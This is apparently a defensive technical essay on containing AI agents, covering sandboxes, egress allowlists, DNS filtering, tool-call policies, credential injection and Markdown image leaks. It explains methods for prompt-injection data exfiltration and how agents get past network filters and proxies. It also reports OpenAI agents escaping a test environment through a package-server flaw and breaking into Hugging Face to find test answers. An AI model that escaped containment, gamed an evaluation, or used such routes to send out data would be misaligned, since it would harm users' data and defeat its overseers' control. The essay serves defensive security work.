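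If three layers each have a 1% chance of containing a usable flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. If a tenth of each layer's flaws would defeat all three, such as a forgotten route around them, the chance is about one in 1,000. The three layers in the preview pane checked different things, but all depended on the program sending every page through them. They shared a failure of complete mediation, the requirement that a reference monitor check every access.

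The attack also didn't depend on persuading the model. In the researchers' demonstration, a developer downloads a project and asks Claude to review what looks like an ordinary test report. The program displays the report, and a script inside it carries out the attack. A model that perfectly resisted prompt injection would also have opened the report, so a low h would have given no protection.

In one sense this supports the claim that software and models fail for different reasons, since the cause was unrelated to the model's judgement. But it also means that we can't treat three software checks as three independent chances to stop an attack, and the same is true of three classifiers.

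### When the agent can find the flaws

Because a hijacked agent can attack the software that confines it, q may not stay small as models get better at finding flaws.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post from May 2026, separates the likelihood of a failure from the damage it could do. Anthropic reports that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, but that the potential damage grows as models gain capabilities and access. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment this year, and TechRadar reports that they did so through a previously unknown flaw in the environment's proxy. This suggests that current models can already find usable flaws in some of the software that contains them.

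As an illustration, a more capable model might lower h from 5% to 1% but raise q from 1% to 10%. An attacker's chance of reaching a permitted goal (h), such as the false summary or the forged email, would then fall from 5% to 1%, but his chance of reaching a blocked one (h × q), such as the escape, would double from 0.05% to 0.1%.

q may not rise so much, because software makers can use the same models to find and repair flaws before attackers do. They can also reduce the amount of software the agent can attack. NVIDIA recommends a virtual machine for this reason, so that the agent's programs don't share the host's kernel. But repairs only protect the people who install them. The kernel flaw that Red Hat describes is already public, so a hijacked agent wouldn't have to discover it to attack a computer without the repair.

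Keeping secrets out of the sandbox is a protection that depends less on the agent's skill. Willison (2026), a programmer who often writes about sandboxes, quotes Anthropic's observation that nobody can exfiltrate credentials that never enter the sandbox, whether the cause is an attacker, the user or a model that finds a "creative" path. An escape could still expose secrets elsewhere on the host, so this protection works best with a strong boundary.

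Karliner recommends retesting an agent's boundary whenever the model, its tools or its permissions change materially. A developer who installs a better model should test the old sandbox again, even if its code and settings haven't changed.

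## Network rules on where an agent may connect

Access keys can be kept out of a sandbox, but an agent usually has to read the private documents it is working on. If someone hijacks the agent, the remaining way to prevent theft is to stop the data from leaving. Default-deny egress does this by blocking outgoing connections to any destination not on an allowlist.

In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a prompt to paste into Claude Code, and the colleague ran it. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step sent the user's cloud access keys to an outside address. Claude sent the keys in 24 of 25 repetitions. Anthropic's learned defences compare the agent's behaviour with what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instructions. The company concludes that only limits on the environment work in such a case: an egress rule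 that blocks the transfer whatever its purpose, and a file rule that keeps the agent from reaching the keys.

NVIDIA's red team found that egress rules hindered its attacks on agents over chat. Without a direct connection to the agent's computer, the testers had to work through the chat, which was slower and less reliable. They still obtained secrets that the agent could read, by coaxing it into repeating them in the chat. No egress rule could have blocked that, since the agent needs the chat to answer its users.

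### From a hostname to a connection

Suppose a hijacked coding agent runs a program that tries to upload a file to the attacker's website. In Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code, the program can reach the internet only through a proxy, a second program outside the sandbox that makes connections on its behalf. The program gives the proxy a hostname, such as github.com, and the proxy checks it against lists of allowed and denied domains. If the attacker's site isn't on the allowlist, the proxy doesn't connect. Programs that can't use a proxy, including most database software, can't connect even to allowed hosts.

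If the hostname is allowed, the proxy looks it up in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names and numerical addresses. The owner of a domain decides which address its name leads to, so the proxy also checks the address. It refuses to connect if the name leads only to the user's own computer or to certain other local addresses, including one from which cloud servers obtain credentials. Otherwise, it opens the connection and relays the data. Older versions of Claude Code connected to whatever address DNS returned.

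Claude Code's allowlist starts empty, but the proxy can still allow connections to unlisted hosts. By default, the user can approve a new host. In one mode a classifier decides, and in the mode that skips permission prompts the proxy lets unlisted hosts through. A strict setting makes the proxy refuse unlisted hosts in every mode. Like the sandbox's file rules, the allowlist doesn't limit the agent's built-in tools, such as the one that fetches web pages.

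In some other sandboxes, a program can look up domain names itself, which can leak data. A DNS query for a name ends up at a server that the domain's owner controls, so a program can send data to the owner by putting it in the name. The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) describes such a gap in an Amazon service where agents run code. The service's "no network access" mode still allowed DNS queries, and researchers at the security company BeyondTrust showed that these queries could carry data out and commands back in.

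BeyondTrust reported the problem in September 2025. Amazon decided that the service was working as intended, told customers who need complete isolation to use a different mode, and recommended filtering DNS traffic. A customer who took "no network access" literally would have wrongly assumed that the service blocked data theft.

Vercel, a cloud-hosting company, closes this gap by applying the same domain rules to DNS queries and connections. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) explains that Vercel's firewall runs on the host, outside the virtual machine, and redirects outgoing connections and DNS queries through itself. Programs don't have to be set up to use a proxy, and they can't switch the firewall off.

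### Checking a domain and inspecting a request

TLS encrypts most web traffic. It usually leaves the hostname readable at the start of the connection but hides the page, the account and the data. A proxy that doesn't decrypt the traffic can detect that a program is contacting github.com, but not whether it is downloading a library or uploading a private file to a stranger's project.

| Point of control | What it can check | What it can't check |
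|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | The name the program looks up | The request that follows |
| Address rule | The numerical address | Which of several sites at that address the program wants |
| Domain rule without decryption | The hostname the program gives | The page, account and data |
| Decrypting proxy | The full request, including the account key | What the service later does with the data |

The program inside the sandbox supplies the hostname, so the hostname can be false. Anthropic warns that a program may be able to name an allowed site and then reach a different one inside the encrypted connection. This is possible when both sites share a hosting network that routes each request by its encrypted contents.

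To inspect the request, a proxy has to stand in for the destination. It decrypts the traffic using a certificate that programs in the sandbox accept, checks the request, then opens a second encrypted connection to the real site. Vercel's firewall does this only for domains the customer specifies. The customer's rules can then depend on the exact page or on the request's method, which is the type of operation. A GET request asks for a page, for example, while a POST request usually submits data.

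According to *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex can restrict methods too. Its limited network mode allows only methods meant for reading, even for domains on the allowlist. The mode also turns off SOCKS5, a general way of relaying traffic, because the proxy can't inspect what passes through an encrypted tunnel.

A rule that limits request methods can block an ordinary file upload but not every leak. A GET request can carry private data in the web address, where whoever runs the site can read it. To prevent that, the rule must check the exact address as well as the method.

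### Uploads into the attacker's account

An allowed destination can still help an attacker if anyone can open an account there, as the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated in *Claude Pirate* (Embrace The Red, October 2025). Claude could run code in a container whose default network setting, "Package managers only", allowed a short list of sites, mostly for downloading software used by programmers. The first entry was Anthropic's own API, which lets other programs use its models and also lets customers store files.

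Rehberger put hidden instructions in a document, together with an access key for his own Anthropic account. When a user asked Claude to summarise the document, the instructions made it save the user's previous conversation to a file and upload the file to Rehberger's account. Claude contacted only an allowed domain. A single upload could be up to 30 megabytes.

The model resisted this attack more than the network rule did. The attack worked on the first try, but Claude then refused for a long time, partly because it found the visible key suspicious. The attack worked again after Rehberger changed the text. The domain rule allowed every version because each used the same permitted connection. The theft was therefore a permitted goal, so its chance of success in the earlier formula was h rather than h × q.

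Rehberger reported the leak on 25 October. An hour later he received a reply closing the report as out of scope because it was a model safety issue. On 30 October Anthropic acknowledged that this was a mistake and that such leaks count as security vulnerabilities. This classification affects who fixes the problem and how. More training might have lowered h, but Rehberger proposed a deterministic fix that would let the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

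In January 2026, the same weakness appeared in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated it with a folder of confidential property documents and an uploaded file containing hidden instructions. Cowork ran its code in a virtual machine with tight network limits, but the allowlist again included Anthropic's API (Willison, 2026).

Anthropic wrote of this case in its May 2026 engineering post that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." Its engineers had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. They now suggest treating it as a grant of capabilities, because an attacker can use any function an allowed domain offers. By the time of the post, the company had added a proxy that intercepts requests to its API and passes only those with the token issued for that session. The proxy rejects an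 attacker's key, so theft by this route is blocked again.

Anthropic could write this rule because it runs the API and issues the tokens, but other sites that accept uploads would need their own rules. Rehberger suspected that other domains on the default list allowed similar leaks, and Anthropic's documentation warns that allowing broad domains such as github.com can let data out.

Anthropic also put the new proxy inside the virtual machine, because its servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's. An agent that gained full control of the virtual machine could presumably tamper with the proxy. Vercel's proxy is better protected from this because it runs outside the virtual machine.

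Leaks of this kind are hard to find afterwards. Anthropic points out that when planted text causes an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

### Services that forward requests or have wider access

Some services fetch web addresses for their customers, for example to import a document. If one of these services is on the allowlist, a hijacked agent can put private data in an address on the attacker's site and ask the service to fetch that address. The sandbox's proxy handles only the connection to the allowed service, which then delivers the data to the attacker. For this reason, Anthropic's new proxy for Cowork also blocks parts of a request that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere.

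An agent can get past network rules by taking control of a service it is allowed to contact, even if that service doesn't offer forwarding. A company might cut its agents off from the internet but let them contact an internal server that supplies software packages. The server needs internet access to obtain those packages, so an agent that takes it over gains that access too. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) says that an allowlist gives a program "the reach of any destination it can take over."

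OpenAI's technical report describes how, in July 2026, agents in one of the company's security evaluations exploited a flaw in such a package server, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents were looking for answers that would help them pass the test. Nobody had hijacked them with planted text, so a low h gives no protection here, as with the flaw in Claude Code's preview pane.

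Each service on the list therefore becomes part of the software that has to contain the agent. If an allowlist has ten services with internet access, and each has an independent 1% chance of a flaw that lets the agent take it over, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is about 9.6%. Each added service also makes it harder to meet Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to verify.

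GitLab's remedies reduce what an agent would gain. An agent that only downloads packages doesn't need the server's administrative functions, so the company can block them. It can also let the server open connections only to the package sources it uses, and send an alert about unusual traffic, such as large outbound transfers. GitLab advises treating any internal service that an untrusted program can contact as if it were exposed to the open internet.

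### Errors in the filter

Network filters can also fail to enforce their lists. Tuttle mentions an empty allowlist that permits everything, although whoever wrote it probably meant it to permit nothing. In another class of error, the software that checks a hostname interprets it differently from the software that makes the connection, so the check approves one destination while the connection goes to another.

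That second error makes the distinction between judging text and judging actions somewhat less clear. A network filter doesn't follow instructions, but it has to process names, certificates and requests that a hijacked agent may have written, so the agent can search for input that the filter handles wrongly.

In October 2026, researchers at the start-up AIR reported that a flaw in Vercel's network filtering could let an agent leak data through an approved server. Vercel had told them it still needed time to find a fix, according to Smalley (2026) in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*. A different flaw affected how Docker's sandboxes enforced the approved destinations for users' access keys. Docker fixed it on 30 November, according to PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk*.

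Anthropic reports that the hypervisor and established isolation tools in its products have been dependable, and that its own allowlist proxy was the part that failed. Engineers have tested the older tools against skilled attackers for years, while much of the filtering software for agents is new. This is a reason to assume a higher q for the network filter than for the virtual machine behind it, though one company's experience isn't enough to estimate how much higher.

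### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

Another option is to remove most live connections instead of filtering them. OpenAI does this with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that it introduced for organisations in February 2026 and extended to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says the setting "deterministically disables" tools that an attacker could use to extract data. The setting turns a feature off entirely if OpenAI can't give strong guarantees for it.

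With the mode on, ChatGPT can't browse the live web or download files for analysis. It may not show images in ordinary replies. The mode also disables deep research, in which ChatGPT investigates a question across many sources, and agent mode, in which it carries out tasks on websites. Code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing workspace, can't access the network.

ChatGPT can still read web pages, but only from copies that OpenAI has stored. Opening a live page sends its address, including any private data the agent has put in it, to the site's server. Opening a stored copy sends no request outside OpenAI's network, so an attacker receives nothing. This works only if OpenAI doesn't fetch missing pages on demand, because those requests could also carry private data. Some results are therefore out of date or unavailable.

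The stored copy and any file the user uploads may still contain planted text. OpenAI's help article *Lockdown Mode* says that the setting doesn't prevent prompt injection and that a hidden instruction could still cause an incorrect answer. An attacker who only wants a false summary can therefore still succeed.

Connected apps, which link ChatGPT to services such as mailboxes and file stores, are another opening. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services, and actions that change something in them, where these conflict with its protections. In workspaces that an organisation manages, administrators choose which apps and actions remain available, and the mode doesn't automatically turn every app off. OpenAI gives them a ranking of the risk that each kind of action could help move data to an attacker:

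| Action | Risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or writing in an untrusted app | High | OpenAI advises enabling only trusted apps |
| Writing in a trusted app where outsiders may see the result | High | An attacker might read what the agent writes |
| Writing in a trusted app where only trusted people see the result | Medium | The action has an effect, but one hidden from the attacker |
| Reading in a trusted app | Medium | It sends out little, but can supply sensitive data to steal |
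| Searching an index that the administrator manages | Medium | It needs fewer live requests, but can expose sensitive data |

The ranking depends on both the type of action and who can see the result. For example, commenting on a public project is riskier than posting the same comment on a private one, although the agent may use the same tool for both. A domain allowlist can't distinguish between them, because both projects are on the same site.

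The ranking covers only data theft. OpenAI rates write actions visible only to trusted colleagues as medium risk. The forged request to accounts would be one of these, although those colleagues are the people the attacker wants to reach.

Lockdown Mode also has no effect on network access in Codex, which developers control separately by choosing the allowed domains and request methods. The mode therefore protects a user's chats, but it doesn't protect her code if she gives Codex broad internet access. She can also turn the mode off for a single chat, and an attacker might try to persuade her to do that, much as Anthropic's researcher persuaded a colleague to paste in a prompt.

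### The cost in lost functions

OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode, which it intends for executives, security teams at prominent organisations and others who handle sensitive information. A lawyer who uploads a confidential contract and asks questions about it would lose little that she needs. Someone who wants today's news, a long research report or help with an online booking would lose most of the product's value.

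The email assistant is a harder case. On a personal account, it might lose live access to the mailbox, which would stop the attack but also the service. In a managed workspace, an administrator could let it read mail but not send any. The user would still get her morning summary, and the assistant couldn't send the forged request to accounts, but she would have to send every reply herself. OpenAI says the restrictions are meant to reduce theft substantially but gives no figure, so an organisation can't easily weigh the benefit against the lost work.

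Network limits can interfere less with agents whose tasks have a predictable order. Tuttle recommends changing the rules as the work proceeds. For example, a coding agent can have access to package sources while trusted software sets up the project, then lose that access before it runs any code it has generated. If it later has to deliver a result, the firewall can briefly allow access to one destination. A hijacked agent would have fewer places to send data and less time to send it, while the coding work could continue largely as before. A research assistant can't work this way, because it often discovers which sites it needs only by reading other sites.

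## Tool allowlists, argument limits and scoped credentials

All the mail the email assistant sends goes through the same server, so a network rule can't distinguish a reply to a customer from a private file forwarded to an attacker. To tell them apart, a program has to check the tool call itself.

### Three levels of permission

An administrator can restrict the assistant's calls at three levels. The broadest is the list of tools. If the list has no tool for sending mail, the model can still write a request to send it, but the harness has nothing to run.

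Argument limits restrict what an allowed tool can do. For example, the sending tool might accept only recipients at the user's company, and the reading tool might open only today's messages.

The last level is the credential, the key or token that a tool presents to the mail service. The service does only what the token allows, so if the token allows reading but not sending, the service will refuse to send a message even if the harness lets the call through. Security engineers call a token limited this way a scoped credential.

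The harness enforces the tool allowlist and argument limits, and the mail service enforces the credential's scope, so a bug in the harness need not defeat all three. They could still fail together if one administrator set them all up from the same mistaken idea of what the assistant needs.

### A policy for one request

Suppose the user asks for a summary of today's mail. A short policy written by hand might be:

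| Level | Rule |
|---|---|
| Tools | Allow reading mail and refuse everything else |
| Arguments | Inbox only, today's date only |
| Credential | A token for her mailbox that can read but not send, and expires after an hour |

One of today's messages is from the attacker and hijacks the assistant. To steal the private file, he needs the assistant to open it and send it to him. The allowlist includes neither action, so the policy blocks the theft. The policy doesn't cover the assistant's reply, because the reply isn't a tool call. An image address in the reply might still leak something from today's mail, but it can't leak a file the assistant never read.

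The policy also blocks the forged request to accounts. The harness refuses to send it, and the token couldn't send it anyway.

The attacker can still cause a false summary, because that requires only permission to read mail and answer the user, and the assistant needs both to do its task. The date limit means that the attacker must get his text into today's inbox, which he can do by sending an email. His chance of success is still h, the chance of hijacking the assistant.

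If the user instead asks the assistant to answer today's customer enquiries, the policy has to permit sending. An administrator could limit recipients to people who wrote today. That would usually block the forged request, because the colleague in accounts probably isn't one of them. But the attacker also wrote today, so a hijacked assistant could reply to him with the contents of other customers' messages.

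Argument limits work best on short values with a fixed meaning, such as an address, a date or a sum of money. They are weaker on free text, such as a command or the body of an email, which an attacker can reword.

Sometimes nobody can specify the right argument value in advance. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a homeowner who asks an agent to give her daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. The tested system fixed the order of the tool calls before the agent read the message. Planted text then replaced the daughter's ID with the attacker's, so the agent made exactly the planned calls but gave the attacker access.

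### The confused deputy

David C's description of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" goes back to a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy. Hardy's deputy was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder, where it kept statistics about its use. Many customers shared the machine, and they could tell the compiler where to save debugging information. One customer named the billing file, which was in the same folder. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

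The permission check correctly confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write to the file, but it did not check who had chosen it. Hardy's solution was capabilities, which combine the name of a resource with the right to use it. A customer would have had to pass the compiler a capability for the billing file, and he had none.

The email assistant is in the same position as the compiler. The attacker can't send mail from the user's account, but the assistant can, so a check on the assistant's permission passes. Hardy's solution is harder to apply here because the user's request and the attacker's text reach the model in the same prompt, and the resulting tool call doesn't record which of them caused it. An administrator can instead restrict the assistant's permissions for each task, for example by giving it the read-only token so that an attacker can't use it to send mail.

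The problem can also spread from one agent to another. Ji and colleagues built an example in which a user installs a third-party web-search agent on a system that already has an agent for the door locks. The search agent has no access to the locks, but its hidden instructions tell it to ask the lock agent to open the front door before each search. The lock agent has permission to open the door and does. Text planted in a web page can start the same sequence through a search agent that has no hidden instructions of its own.

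### Approving a tool and approving a request

A user who approves a tool as a whole approves many future requests at once. She may let it use the internet to check the weather forecast, but the same approval also covers uploading her files.

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) separates vetting, which decides whether to admit a tool at all, from runtime authorisation, which decides whether a particular call is acceptable for the current task. Internet access might be acceptable for a weather query but not after the agent has read sensitive local data. Each call may be harmless alone, so a check that considers one call at a time can miss the danger of combining them.

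Vetting tools is difficult even before anyone makes a request, because a malicious tool can do what its description says while hiding harmful code. Ravindran and Deochake tested 16 tools, half of them malicious versions of real ones. Their logical rules were 88% accurate when based on each tool's description, system calls and observed effects. Adding source code analysis exposed more risky behaviour but also made the rules block more legitimate tools that had powerful functions.

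The runtime authorisation test used 20 scenarios to compare the logical rules with a conventional scoring program and a language model that interpreted the same policy. All three classified every scenario correctly. Removing the rules about combinations of calls and about whether a tool's behaviour matched its description substantially reduced performance. The test is too small and too easy to show which kind of enforcement is best, but it supports checking a call together with what came before it.

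### Progent's rules on tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) provides a small language for writing policies like the one for today's mail. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on its arguments. A condition can require an exact value or text that fits a pattern, or it can accept anything. Ordinary software compares every tool call with the rules. If no rule matches, it blocks the call and returns an error to the agent, which can then continue its task.

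In Progent's main example, a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice lists under "TODOs for the week". Alice asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. One of those emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. By then, the policy allows the agent to read the 20 most recent emails and to post on Slack if the recipient is the user. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the forwarding, and the agent still posts the summary.

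It would have been hard to write this policy in advance, because the user's request mentions neither Slack nor a summary. More generally, Shi and colleagues say that a policy broad enough for every task won't block attacks, while a policy for one task will be too narrow for the others. In their current version, a language model writes and updates the policy. The attack results they report come from that version and therefore don't measure how well hand-written rules perform.

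Hand-written rules may be more useful as outer limits. Progent accepts generic policies that apply to every task, so an organisation could, for example, forbid payments above a certain sum even if a task's own policy allows them.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on the policy being correct and complete. Progent can check policies for type errors and overlapping conditions, but writing them by hand is still error-prone, and these checks can't detect that an administrator has approved the wrong recipient. Progent also checks only tool calls, so it doesn't address attacks on the agent's text output, such as the false summary.

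### SEAgent's rules on sequences of calls

Ji and colleagues provide more direct evidence on hand-written policies, because they wrote four for their system, SEAgent, and measured the results. SEAgent is a form of mandatory access control, in which central rules set what each program may do and the program can't relax them.

SEAgent relies on labels that record whether each tool acts on local data, outside data or physical objects; whether it reads, writes or executes; and how sensitive the action is. Two more labels record whether the tool's results come from a trusted source and whether they contain personal data. As the agent works, SEAgent keeps a graph of the information that has passed between tools and agents. Before each new call, it checks whether the graph contains a path that a policy forbids.

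One policy blocks write or execute actions of moderate or high sensitivity after an outside tool has returned unfiltered content. Another blocks sending email after a tool has returned highly sensitive personal data. The other two block any action above low sensitivity if it follows from an unfiltered database or an unverified agent. The policy on unverified agents stops the malicious search agent from opening the front door.

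SEAgent resets its graph after each round with the user, so it must also clear the agent's context. Otherwise, an instruction on a web page could lead the agent to grant access on the next request, and SEAgent would no longer have a record connecting that action to the page. When a later request needs earlier information, SEAgent restores both the information and its place in the graph.

Ji and colleagues used two collections of attacks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, in which planted text is meant to redirect a tool-using agent. They measured performance on ordinary tasks separately, using a task set called API-Bank.

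| Measure | Unprotected agent | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 39.14% | 0% |
| Successful attacks, InjecAgent | 7% to 80%, depending on the category | 0% |
| Correct results, API-Bank average | 72.97% | 68.29% |
| Correct results, API-Bank tasks with two tools | 74.39% | 50.00% |

Ji and colleagues call the overall difference on API-Bank modest, but the drop for tasks with two tools is large. SEAgent's memory may explain more of this drop than its policies do, because the score for these tasks fell only from 79.27% to 71.34% in a version of the test without that memory. In that version, SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks, both of which involved looking something up on Wikipedia and then trying to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would prevent these errors. But anyone can edit Wikipedia,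 so this would also let an attacker's text through.

The 0% for AgentDojo is less surprising given what the policies forbid. Most serious attacks require the agent to read a stranger's text and then do something consequential. SEAgent blocks that sequence, which many honest tasks also need. If an administrator labelled incoming mail as unfiltered and posting on Slack as moderately sensitive, SEAgent would block the Alice task as well as the attack on it. Ji and colleagues report task success on other test sets but not on AgentDojo, so their results don't show how many of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks the policies would block. They also tested tasks involving several agents, but switched off policy enforcement for those tests.

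Their threat model assumes an attacker who knows the system's design and tools, but they test only attacks from existing collections and a variant that plants the same kind of text in a database. They wrote no attacks specifically to get around the four policies. This omission matters less than it would for a learned defence, because better wording can't change a tool's label. An attacker who adapted would look for a mislabelled tool or a harmful action that the policies permit, such as one with a low sensitivity rating.

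SEAgent and Progent also differ in how they treat calls that match no rule. Progent blocks them, so if an administrator forgets a rule, a task fails and the user will probably complain. SEAgent allows them, so a forgotten rule may go unnoticed until someone exploits the gap. A SEAgent policy can also leave the decision to the user, who can choose to allow the same pattern permanently. This creates a new rule that takes priority over the general ones.

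### Limits on combinations of permissions

Simpler advice is to avoid giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world all at once. Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect private data and send it to the attacker, and removing any one of the three prevents this theft.

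Meta extended this idea in October 2025 with its "Agents Rule of Two", under which an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three shouldn't work without supervision, such as a person's approval. The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing something, which can do harm even if no data leaves.

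Under the Rule of Two, the assistant could do any two of three things: read strangers' emails, access private data or sensitive systems, and send messages. If it could read private mail and send messages, it couldn't read anything from outside, though a colleague's stolen account would undermine that restriction.

Limiting an agent to two of the properties doesn't prevent every attack. The first arrangement still allows the false summary. The third has no private file to steal, but an agent that answers the public from a company's address could still send false statements in the company's name.

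The main objection is that useful agents often need all three. An assistant that answers customers has to read what they write, look up their orders and reply. A coding agent may need to read public documentation, work on private code and run commands. If the rule requires a person to approve all of this work, it removes much of the reason for having an agent.

An organisation can sometimes split the work between sessions. One session could read a customer's email and extract an order number, and another could look up the order and reply. This helps if ordinary software checks that only an order number passes between them. If the first session passes on a free-text summary instead, an attacker's instructions in the email may reach the second session.

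SEAgent's policies restrict the order of actions instead of the whole set of permissions. An agent can have tools for reading personal data and for sending email, but it can't send email after reading highly sensitive personal data. This permits more work than removing one of the tools, but it would still stop a user from forwarding a medical letter to her insurer.

### Keys that stay outside the sandbox

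Codex's cloud version removes secrets before the agent starts, but many agents need a key while they work, if only to contact the company that runs their model. A hijacked agent that can read the key can copy it for the attacker, who can use it from another computer long after the session ends. In April 2026, Daytona, which provides sandboxes for agents, told affected customers to replace their API keys because a flaw had exposed a credential held inside the sandbox (Daytona, 2026). The flaw could not be exploited in sandboxes that gave programs no administrator rights.

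Credential injection lets an agent use a key without having it. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes how this works in Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in small virtual machines. The real key stays on the host, and the sandbox contains only a placeholder. When the agent contacts a service, a proxy on the host intercepts the request and adds the key before passing the request on. If the agent prints its settings or sends them to an attacker, it reveals the placeholder, not the key.

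Docker similarly protects the private keys for SSH, a common way of logging in to other computers. Programs in the sandbox can have the host sign data with the key, but they can't read or copy the key.

The proxy must also control which destinations receive the key. Agenta's *API Keys Are Hidden from Agent Sandboxes* describes a version that ties each key to a single hostname, so a request to any other host carries only the placeholder. Docker's built-in services can each have several domains. The GitHub key, for example, goes to six.

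When the proxy injects the key into requests, a hijacked agent can't copy the key but can still use it. The proxy becomes what Hardy called a confused deputy, because it adds the user's authority to any matching request without checking whether the user wanted it. If a GitHub key allows changes to all of the user's projects, a hijacked agent may be able to change any of them until the session ends. Docker makes service keys available to all of a user's sandboxes by default, although the user can limit a key to one sandbox.

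The key's scope therefore matters even if nobody can steal the key. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment in which Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 software packages containing decoy keys for AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic. Bots used some of the AWS keys within seconds, and someone emptied the OpenAI and Anthropic accounts.

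In the second round, some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions, and nobody used those to run a model at the researchers' expense. This supports limiting what each key can do, though the thieves were looking for any valuable key and could move on to the next one. An attacker targeting a particular user has more reason to find out what a restricted key still permits.

### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

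A flaw that Docker fixed on 30 November 2026 shows that a virtual machine can work correctly while the software outside it gives away a key. The flaw involved kits, which are packages that configure an agent and specify the services it needs. When a developer first runs a third-party kit, Docker asks her to approve its use of a key and records the domains that may receive it. According to Docker's documentation, she must approve any new domains the kit later requests.

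The software didn't enforce this on later runs. It checked that the developer had approved the service but no longer checked the destination, according to *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. A malicious update to the kit could therefore change the destination to the attacker's server, and Docker's proxy would send the real key there without asking her. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) adds that the logs didn't show when a request had included the key, so the activity looked legitimate.

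Payton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found the flaw, which affected 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. According to PCQuest, the demonstration used a test key for Anthropic, and the published findings don't confirm any widespread attacks.

The proxy outside the virtual machine and the model released the key, so nothing had to escape from the virtual machine and nobody had to hijack the model. The approval had the same weakness as approving a whole tool, because the developer agreed to one destination and the software treated this as agreement to any destination the kit later specified.

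A separate network rule could have blocked the connection to the attacker's server, but only if its list of destinations came from outside the kit. According to Docker's documentation, a kit contains both network permissions and rules for injecting keys. If the software accepted changes to both in one update, a single malicious author could have defeated two deterministic layers at once.

The repaired version requires the destination to match the one the developer approved, and treats an approval with no recorded destination as missing. Developers who used an affected version with a malicious kit still need to replace their keys, because the update can't undo a theft. The harm a thief could do with a stolen key depends on its scope. A GitHub key, for example, might expose a company's private code, but only the code that key can access.

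## Links, images and previews that send data out

Displaying the email assistant's reply can send data out even if the assistant makes no further tool call. Most chat programs accept Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, which lets a writer include an image by giving its web address. To show the image, the user's browser sends that address to the server, including any private data that a hijacked assistant has put in it. The image can be a single transparent pixel, so the user may notice nothing.

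In this attack, the assistant only writes text, and the request comes from the user's browser, which can normally contact any website. The request doesn't pass through the sandbox, so its egress rules can't block it, however strict they are.

### Which program sends the request

An ordinary link can carry data in the same way, but the attacker receives it only if the user clicks. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one such leak, in which a phishing email made the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot search the user's inbox and add the results to a link in a form the user couldn't see. Microsoft learned of the flaw in February 2024 and fixed it that July.

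In messaging apps, a link can send data out without anyone clicking it. When a link arrives in a chat, Slack or Telegram may request the page to show a preview of its title and picture, and that request contains the full address. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that OpenClaw, an agent people can talk to through such apps, was vulnerable to this attack in its default Telegram configuration. One line in OpenClaw's settings turns the previews off. An app that posts to Slack can also opt out of previews for its own messages, as Willison (2024) noted. Both fixes require someone to know that the messaging app makes these requests.

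Even a message to the user herself can leak data. Microsoft's agent Copilot Cowork could email the user's inbox without her approval. According to Willison, these emails could contain images from outside websites, so opening an email could send data to an attacker. The data could include a link that lets anyone who has it download a file from OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage.

| Route | What sends the request | When | What can stop it |
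|---|---|---|---|
| Web tool | The agent's harness or sandbox | During the task | An egress rule |
| Image in the reply | The user's browser | When the reply appears | A browser rule on image sources |
| Link in the reply | The user's browser | When she clicks | Removing the link, or a warning |
| Link preview | The messaging service | When the message arrives | Turning previews off |
| Image in an email to the user | Her mail program | When she opens the email | Blocking outside images |

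### Content security policies and their lists

Browsers already had a way to restrict images, called a content security policy (CSP). A website sends this policy with a page to list the domains from which the browser may load images, scripts and other content. The browser checks each image against the list as it loads. The model can't edit the list, and rewording the answer doesn't change which domain the browser contacts. Rehberger reported the image leak to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and he recalls in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that Microsoft added a CSP to Bing Chat that May.

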